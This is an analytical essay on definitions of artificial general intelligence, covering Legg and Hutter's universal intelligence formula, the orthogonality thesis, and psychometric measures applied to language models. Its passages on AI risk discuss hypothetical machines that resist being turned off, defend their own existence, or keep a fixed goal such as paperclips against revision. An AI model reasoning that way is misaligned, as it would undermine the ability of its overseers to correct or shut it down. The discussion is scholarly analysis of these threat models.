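# Intelligence, Wisdom and Will in Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

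## What intelligence, wisdom and will mean, and how they entered definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do almost any mental task at about the human level, unlike specialised programs that only play chess or diagnose diseases. Several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI, but there is no agreement on what would count. The disagreement is partly about how able the machine must be, and partly about whether ability is enough or a general intelligence must also have goals of its own and good judgement about which goals to pursue.

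An imaginary AI system answers requests through a text box. A mathematician gives it a problem she has worked on for a year, and it returns a correct proof by evening. It also improves an engineer's poor turbine design. It does nothing unless asked. When the mathematician asks which of ten open problems deserves the next decade of her life, its ranking is no better than chance. The proof suggests that the system is intelligent in the everyday sense, but it shows no sign of a will and lacks wisdom, at least about which problems are worth solving. Whether it would be an AGI depends on which of the three qualities a definition includes. A similar division of labour appears in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which describes deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people.

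### Capability, agency, will and wisdom

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel began with dictionary definitions of intelligence, such as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". They added that general intelligence does this in a variety of domains, not only in chess, mathematics or rugby. They described going beyond this definition as "subtle though not unrewarding".

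Because the meaning of "intelligence" is disputed, narrower terms that do not presuppose an answer are useful. Capability means what a system can do when someone sets it a task, whatever the purpose. A locksmith is equally capable whether she opens a door for the owner or for a burglar. Skill means performance on one kind of task, however the performer acquired it. A child who has memorized the times tables and a child who works out each product may be equally skilled at multiplication, and a pocket calculator is more skilled than either. Definitions of AGI differ on whether a large enough collection of skills amounts to general intelligence.

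Agency, autonomy and will are easy to confuse. Agency means choosing actions to achieve a goal, whoever set it. A courier who finds a bridge closed and takes the ferry instead shows agency, even though the customer chose the destination. Autonomy means working for long stretches without step-by-step human instruction. A dishwasher that runs unattended for two hours has some autonomy but hardly any agency, because it chooses almost nothing. A chess program that makes one move each time its owner presses a key has some agency, because it chooses the move in order to win, but hardly any autonomy, because it then waits for the next key press.

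Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it as a continuous property with several dimensions, which depends on how far a system directs itself, how far it can manage without help, and where people use it. The same paper counts autonomy as one component of agency, alongside efficacy, generality and goal complexity. Its experiments held the other components fixed, so more agency always meant more autonomy, but outside such experiments the components can vary separately.

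Will is a stronger condition than agency or autonomy. It means having lasting goals of one's own, which one sets, endorses or revises. A builder who puts up a house from a client's plans may work unsupervised for eight months and solve problems all the way, which takes a great deal of agency and autonomy. It is the client who wanted a house by the sea, who still wants it after the first winter storm, and who may yet give it up for a flat in town. (The builder has a will too, of course, but he exercised it when he took the job, and following the plans does not call for much more of it.)

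Wisdom, finally, means good judgement about what to aim at and how to act when a problem has no calculable answer. An actuary can calculate how long a man of eighty-five is likely to live, but arithmetic cannot settle whether his daughter should move him out of the house where he has spent fifty years. Some answers to that question are still plainly better than others. Wisdom in this sense does not require much will about the matter being judged, since a good adviser can judge well about somebody else's life and want nothing from it. A strong will does not bring wisdom either, because a person can hold on firmly to a bad plan.

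### Language models, chatbots and agents

Much of the current debate about AGI concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight. In the first stage of training, the network predicts how passages from an enormous quantity of text continue, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make the right continuation more likely. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the network learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model" with a broad stock of information. Developers then usually train the base model further to answer questions and carry out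 tasks. Many newer models also use extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which has helped most in mathematics, coding and science.

A chatbot is an LLM with a conversational interface. The user types, the model replies, and nothing more happens until the user types again. An AI agent puts the same kind of model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The model writes an action, such as a command to search a folder or run a program. The harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model chooses its next action. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or a limit in the harness stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on the environment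 and on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. It also describes a sharp rise in the use of agents during 2025, as their levels of autonomy rose too.

The system behind the text box is a chatbot. If its owner placed the same model in a harness that supplies tools and memory, it might work on the turbine for a week without further instruction, gaining agency and autonomy without any change to its weights. The engineer would still have typed in the goal, though, and tools and memory alone do not give the model will, in the sense of lasting goals that it sets or revises.

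### The wording of the definitions, 1997 to 2025

One of the earliest definitions of AGI appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a draft for a conference talk about arms races. The paper argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated militaries would make an armed peace between rival powers unstable. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any competence that their application does not strictly require. He cared whether they could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

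Two features of Gubrud's account bear on later disputes. First, whoever gives the orders sets the goals, since he pictured an automated war machine that goes into action on command, "without delay or resistance". Second, he treated calculation and recall as tools for a reasoner. A computer that could think a problem through would also have direct access to number-crunching processors and databases of hard facts, which is one reason he expected that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability.

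Wisdom appeared a year later, in a definition of something beyond AGI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in "practically every field", and his examples of fields were social skills, creativity in science and "general wisdom". This treats wisdom as a field in which a mind can do better or worse. Bostrom did not explain in the definition what general wisdom consists of. He left open what such an intellect would run on (a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would have subjective experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition does not mention goals or starting work unprompted.

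Müller and Bostrom later used a plainer standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which has become common in surveys of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as a system that equals or beats an ordinary person's performance in most professions. This definition does not mention wisdom, although judges and hospice nurses seem to need some to do their jobs.

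Autonomy entered definitions of AGI with the researchers who made AGI the name of a field. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that their body of work had never had a name and that they were naming it, though Gubrud had used the phrase ten years earlier in his paper on security. Wang (2007), in the same book, recounts that many of these researchers saw "AGI" as simply the original "AI" and added the G to separate it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the older label.

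In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin defined AGI systems, "loosely speaking", as those that possess "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were created. The opening chapter went further and described a program that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", strengths, weaknesses and predispositions. Goertzel and Pennachin also applied this requirement to real projects. In their view, Soar, a long-running attempt to build a unified model of human cognition, was a "disembodied problem-solving tool" because its builders had not designed it to have real autonomy or self-understanding.

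They also explained why they preferred the new name to "human-level intelligence". Human competence varies widely across kinds of tasks, and they saw no generally applicable way to define a human level for machines whose design is nothing like a human mind. But "general" can also be read in several ways. Wang distinguishes between a machine that can solve every problem humans can solve, one that can solve every computable problem, and one that can at least attempt any problem it can represent. He mentions a fourth reading, used only by critics, in which the machine solves every problem without exception.

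The self-control clause did not become a standard part of the definition, even among its originators. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 volume, Wang and Goertzel described AGI roughly as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not confined to any narrow collection of problems or domains, and including the ability to generalise broadly to fundamentally new areas. This rough description covers breadth and learning but omits self-understanding.

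OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, brought economic value into the wording by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with people at work and measures breadth by the share of valuable work that the systems do better. The charter does not specify how much autonomy counts as high. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define the term. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two later economic definitions in its summary *AGI*, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. METR itself reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that take months.

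Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most recent of the five main definitions in *A Definition of AGI*. To count as AGI, a machine must match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. They score machines against this standard by adapting tests of human mental abilities. They reject economic value as a criterion because the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

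Hendrycks and colleagues name self-directed kinds of AI separately from AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can conduct all AI research and development without human input. They say these and other strategically relevant kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. Their list also includes superintelligence, which they define, citing a 2014 book by Bostrom, as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The entry does not mention general wisdom, which Bostrom had named in 1998.

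The table compares the core wording of the five definitions. Bostrom's is a definition of superintelligence, and the other four are definitions of AGI.

| Definition | Breadth | Autonomy | Wisdom | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Yes: "general knowledge" | No | No | No, though it includes industrial use |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Yes: "practically every field" | No | Yes: "general wisdom" | No |
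| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Yes: "a variety of contexts" | Yes: "autonomous self-control" | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Yes: "most" valuable work | Yes: "highly autonomous" | No | Yes: "economically valuable work" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Yes: "cognitive versatility" | No | No | No |

The two entries for autonomy differ slightly in meaning. In Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, the word appears alongside self-understanding, and their opening chapter, which mentions worries and predispositions, comes close to describing a will. OpenAI's phrase could describe a system that works alone for weeks towards goals its owner chose. None of the five definitions explicitly requires a machine to set, endorse or revise lasting goals of its own. Bostrom told TRT World that such differences did not matter much while AGI was still very far away, but become relevant as it gets closer.

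## Intelligence as the ability to achieve any goal

The simplest view of general intelligence defines it as skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. A machine that wipes out malaria and one that spreads it could then be equally intelligent, if they achieved their goals equally well in equally varied conditions.

The best-known wording of this idea comes from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. Legg and Hutter found that intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, relates to the agent's success at some objective, and depends on how well the agent adapts when objectives and environments change. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".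 This leaves out part of what they collected. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought the fundamental faculty was "judgement, otherwise called good sense", but in Legg and Hutter's definition judgement matters only as far as it helps the agent achieve its goals.

### Agent, environment and reward

The same year, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their sentence into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They begin with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment produces an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, the agent (π) is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment (μ) is the same kind of rule for the next observation and reward.

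One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether they will show no heads, one head or two, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar won or missed is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The player can learn the aim of the game from the payouts, without being told. Legg and Hutter wanted this feature because a machine, like a dog, may not understand instructions.

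The next step is to score how well an agent does in one environment. The score could be the sum of its rewards, but that total depends on when one stops counting. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every turn. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. Researchers often discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but the choice of rate would then affect which agent counted as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoided this choice by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that each environment has its own weighting of earlier and later rewards built in. The value V of an agent in an environment is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

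A single V measures one skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would have a very high V for chess. But if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. To capture this difference, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's V over every environment that a computer program can describe and that keeps to the limit on rewards. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all count equally.

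### The weights and a worked example

Simpler environments get more weight. The complexity K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine", meaning a basic computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random-looking string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit in that shortest program halves the weight.

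The reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns is behaving intelligently, and the weights ensure that this expectation is rewarded on average. However, a complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

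Putting the pieces together gives an agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ

Suppose there are only two environments. The simple one has K = 3 and therefore a weight of 1/8, or 0.125. The complex one has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32, or 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, and agent B earns 0.6 and 0.8.

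| Agent | Simple environment (K = 3) | Complex environment (K = 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 | 0.1 × 0.03125 = 0.0031 | about 0.116 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.0750 | 0.8 × 0.03125 = 0.0250 | 0.100 |

Agent B has a higher plain average (0.7 against 0.5) and much more even scores, but it loses because it scored too low in the simple environment, where a point is worth four in the complex one. Even a perfect 1.0 in the complex environment would have raised its total to only 0.106, and it would still have lost. "General" in this formula therefore means a high weighted total over a great many environments. An agent can reach such a total despite doing badly in some environments, as long as those environments take a long program to describe.

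Narrow specialists still score badly, because they fail in nearly every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and they conclude that it would outscore Deep Blue. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in other environments. The formula also doesn't favour the human mix of abilities. Much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human sense organs, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The formula can be used to compare agents, but it doesn't specify the score at which AGI begins.

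The scale also depends on the reference machine. If another machine needed 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, agent B would score higher, at about 0.119 to 0.041. Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but they acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists.

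It is also impossible to calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore built an approximate test. They generated random programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the test doesn't need to weight them separately. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

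### A goal that comes from outside

In this framework the agent always tries to maximise reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter admitted that this is artificial, since human pain and pleasure arise inside the person rather than coming from the outside world. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards would make the framework meaningless, because the perfect agent would award itself the maximum for ever. They suggested that taking drugs might be the human equivalent. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment. Legg and Hutter made this system part of the environment for convenience.

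Scoring highly therefore requires agency but not a will. An agent that set and revised its own lasting goals would get no extra points for doing so, and would lose points whenever those goals led it away from the reward.

Wisdom is a more awkward case. Legg and Hutter hold that understanding, free will, emotion and the like matter only as far as they affect performance, and presumably they would say the same of wisdom. An environment could reward an agent for giving good advice to a woman who is deciding whether to move her elderly father out of his house, but somebody would first have to decide which advice was good. The agent could then score well by learning what that judge liked, and would get no credit for noticing that the judge's views were mistaken. The system behind the text box would lose points for its poor ranking of open problems only in environments that score such rankings.

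Other researchers do not accept that reaching goals is the essence of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats reward optimisation as one of six leading candidate definitions. Another is learning efficiency, the basis of a rival measure by François Chollet. Chen prefers a definition that combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

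### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that even very high intelligence, understood as skill at reaching goals, would hardly restrict which goals a mind could have. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as steps towards something else. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. His examples include a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that only seeks to maximize the number of paperclips.

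He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence". Bostrom meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", where means-ends reasoning is working out how to get what one wants. He illustrated this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except any that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom did not need to take a side, because the man might still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in this sense. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, a later defence of the thesis, suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality"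 as a better term, since "intelligence" has too many other connotations.

The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A person who believes that a glass contains water will drink only if she also wants a drink. If Hume was right, a machine could come to believe every truth there is, including truths about what is good, without acquiring any particular motive. Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire.

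When intelligence is defined this narrowly, the thesis is hard to deny but also less surprising. It still has some content, since it would be false if, for example, no mind could plan well over long periods unless it was curious or cared about others.

Bostrom concluded that people cannot assume a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or a taste for contemplation. His 1998 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", which is compatible with this conclusion if wisdom there means a skill. A machine could then give wise advice on request even if its only goal was to make paperclips. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead treats intelligence as working within a goal and wisdom as asking whether the goal is worth the effort. It argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false.

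### Müller and Cannon's objection

Writers on AI risk use the orthogonality thesis as a premise. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) give the standard argument two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at serving a given goal, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not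 follow.

They then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout, but found that neither meaning worked. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with general intelligence far beyond the human level should be able to do so too, which makes it doubtful that such a machine could have just any goal. Instrumental intelligence, on the other hand, may not be dangerous enough for the argument. Computers already play chess and Go far better than people without threatening anyone, because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

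To become a threat, a Go program would have to consider more than the board and realise, for instance, that it depends on electricity. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem has become and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to resemble the general. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why a program capable of the first thought would be incapable of the second.

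Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that this distinction is unnecessary. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it need not conclude that it would be. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false for this program once the number of wins is held constant, and an intelligent reasoner rejects false claims. If "bad" means something else, such as "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program may well agree that killing everyone is bad and still do it, because following the Ten Commandments is not one of its goals. Häggström could not think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he thought the argument could use instrumental intelligence in both premises.

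In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter proposed a version of AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, but it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure and always pursues the same goal. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about goals at all, so it is not evidence about agents that can.

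AIXI would learn to write excellent essays about which goals are worth having if its environment rewarded them, but it would go on pursuing reward exactly as before. By Legg and Hutter's definition, AIXI lacks no intelligence, because the ability to change its goals in response to such reflections would not raise its score. Those who consider this ability part of general intelligence will find the definition incomplete. Either way, Müller and Cannon have a point about AGI, because evidence that a narrow skill can serve any goal does not by itself show that a mind with the full human range of abilities could have any goal.

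### The charge that Bostrom shifts his ground

A forum essay from December 2018, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It distinguishes three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most or all human mental tasks, a single quantity measurable like IQ, and skill at means-ends reasoning. Bostrom's forecast that a machine could rapidly improve itself depends on intelligence being a single quantity that can contribute to its own growth. His claim that the machine would excel at everything from science to manipulating people requires the full range of human abilities. According to the essay, a goal as absurd as making paperclips is plausible only for a pure means-ends reasoner, because someone who can ponder moral dilemmas and interpret poetry would hardly remain convinced that only paperclips matter.

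A reader replied in the comments that a machine could improve several abilities at once, so growth does not require a single quantity. The reader also pointed out that history has plenty of people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy who wanted terrible things, and that the paperclips stand for alien goals in general. The human examples count against the idea that broad ability guarantees decent goals. They are weaker evidence that a capable mind could have a goal as strange as making paperclips, because human minds, as Bostrom stressed, form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds.

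*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a version of this charge about probability. It says that advocates of AI safety argue only that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible in theory, but then rely on a stronger claim about how likely they are. Bostrom's paper supports only the weaker claim. A footnote says that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might not be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids confusing the two claims by saying that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this wording, engineers cannot assume that a capable machine will have the goals they want, but the thesis does not establish how often things would go wrong. Whether capable machines tend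 to adopt certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, is a separate question.

Some recent objections apply only to the stronger claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom had already agreed that evolved creatures would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, but he argued that an artificial mind need not. An LLM trained on human writing may still inherit some of these concerns. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models on situations from science fiction, reports that models seem to gain common sense as they approach general intelligence, and that this makes the paperclip story unlikely. That is a reason to expect fewer absurd goals from models like the ones tested, but it cannot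 rule out a highly intelligent machine with such a goal. Picking the sensible option in a story also shows mainly that a model knows which option is sensible.

### Would a good enough reasoner drop a bad goal?

Most of these objections assume that a really intelligent machine would recognise that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Häggström replies that the machine would judge any new goal by the final goal it already has. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is deciding whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. Its only final goal at that moment is making paperclips, so it would choose whichever option leads to more of them, which is nearly always to keep its current goal.

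A paperclip maximiser would change its goal if it expected the change to result in more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser will adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser accepts at once. Bostrom lists less dramatic cases, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already has the goal of becoming compassionate.

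People seem to change their minds about final goals more freely than this. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child later for its own sake, though they don't care much for children now. Häggström attributes much of this flexibility to confusion, arguing that people try out one goal after another because they lack a clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any. On his account, revising one's goals, which is a large part of having a will, is not a sign of superior intelligence and may come from not knowing what one wants.

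Häggström conceded that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubted that they were all true. He also admitted that his argument was somewhat circular, because he had assumed from the start that a superintelligence could have a stable goal like making paperclips. Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if moral facts existed and motivated everyone who fully understood them, since a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them. But this defence relies on the narrow conception of intelligence that Müller and Cannon objected to.

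People who believe in objective moral truths can still accept the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and it does not extend to beliefs. One self-described moral realist in the online discussion granted that a paperclip maximiser could work out that making paperclips is wrong.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, that reflection might lead minds towards a limited number of stable goals, more than the single one that an irresistible morality would dictate but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. A participant in the online discussion gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow more intelligent. Each might drop some inconsistent opinions but never change sides, because their original attachment came from history, not from an argument. If minds are like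 this, designers could not give an AI just any lasting goal, but its initial goals would still affect which ones it settled on.

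## Intelligence as the full set of human mental abilities, including calculation and recall

The psychometric view starts from the abilities people have, to which Legg and Hutter's formula gives no special weight. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental traits with tests. On this view, a machine is generally intelligent if it can match an educated adult on everything such tests measure, from solving unfamiliar puzzles to adding up a bill and remembering a phone number.

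### How test scores become abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at repeating lists of digits. Spearman proposed that a single underlying quantity explained the pattern, and he called it g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

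Researchers use factor analysis to infer abilities from such correlations. They look for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for the correlations among many test scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, or differences between people. If there are n tests and every pair correlates at r, this total captures a share of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.4, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%. With ten unrelated tests, it would be 10%, the same as one test contributes by itself. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the typical range for people.

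The general factor doesn't fully explain the correlations between tests. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the general factor. If two tests had nothing else in common, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings, so two vocabulary tests with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at 0.49. If they correlate at 0.8, they must share something besides the general factor. When tests of reading and general knowledge also correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, psychologists infer a broad ability, in this case acquired knowledge.

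Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers. At the top is g. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving new kinds of problem), crystallized knowledge, working memory, long-term memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span and speed at simple sums. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life than crystallized knowledge. This difference suggests that the two are separate abilities.

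Psychologists disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. But test scores could also correlate because the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes, or because abilities help each other to develop, as when a child who reads well learns more facts. In either case, g would be a useful summary of a person's scores but would not cause them.

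CHC theory includes arithmetic, memory and speed because people's scores on them correlate with their scores on other mental abilities. A psychologist asks someone to repeat seven digits backwards mainly because, in people, performance on this task is also evidence of how well they reason and learn.

### Whether machine abilities go together

A pocket calculator does sums faster than any person but can do almost nothing else that intelligence tests measure, so its arithmetic is no sign of reasoning. Correlations among abilities are properties of the population tested, and people all share one basic brain design. A population of calculators, chess programs and translation software would probably show no general factor.

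LLMs' scores on different tests are more strongly correlated than people's. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 LLMs in 2024 and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Krakauer found 90% with only 19 models and five benchmarks. By this measure alone, LLMs have more general intelligence, in Spearman's sense, than people do.

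There are good reasons not to take this figure at face value. Companies design each model to improve on the last, so later models do better than early ones at everything, which is enough to produce strong correlations. Different companies also train on much the same internet text and work to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size (the number of weights). No comparable measure predicts human performance so well. When Kearns built a statistical model that treated size separately from capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit to the data improved.

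The correlations may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models that write out long chains of reasoning arrived. The two groups contained only eight and four models, so this is weak evidence at best.

Even a stable factor wouldn't show that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that, in one case, models' scores on psychometric instruments made for people failed to predict how the models ranked on matching behavioural tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These are attitudes rather than abilities, but memory test scores also need to be checked against behaviour on matching tasks.

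This leaves two possible reasons for counting arithmetic towards general intelligence. It may be evidence of other abilities, or it may count simply because it is one of the things a human mind can do. Both reasons apply to people, but the first is doubtful for machines, so a definition of AGI built on CHC theory has to rely mostly on the second.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the best-known definition of this kind. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to do well on other tests too, but the researchers accept that this may not be true of AI. They therefore treat reasoning as one of ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A score of 100% means AGI.

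The abilities are divided into smaller tasks, which have pass marks and are worth a few points each. To get full marks for arithmetic, a model must solve word problems as well as bare sums. A score above 95% on a benchmark of school problems is enough, unless the model has memorized the answers. To pass the test for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), a model must answer a set of short factual questions without searching the internet and make up fewer than 5% of its answers. For long-term memory, it must remember information in a new session. The examiner might tell it a story and ask about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Some tasks have no fixed set of questions, so graders can give the same model different totals.

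The standard is stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. To get full marks for induction, the discovery of hidden rules, an AI must reach the 90th percentile on a well-known pattern test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not simply a person with a degree.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The last column of the table applies their weights to a pocket calculator, which they did not score.

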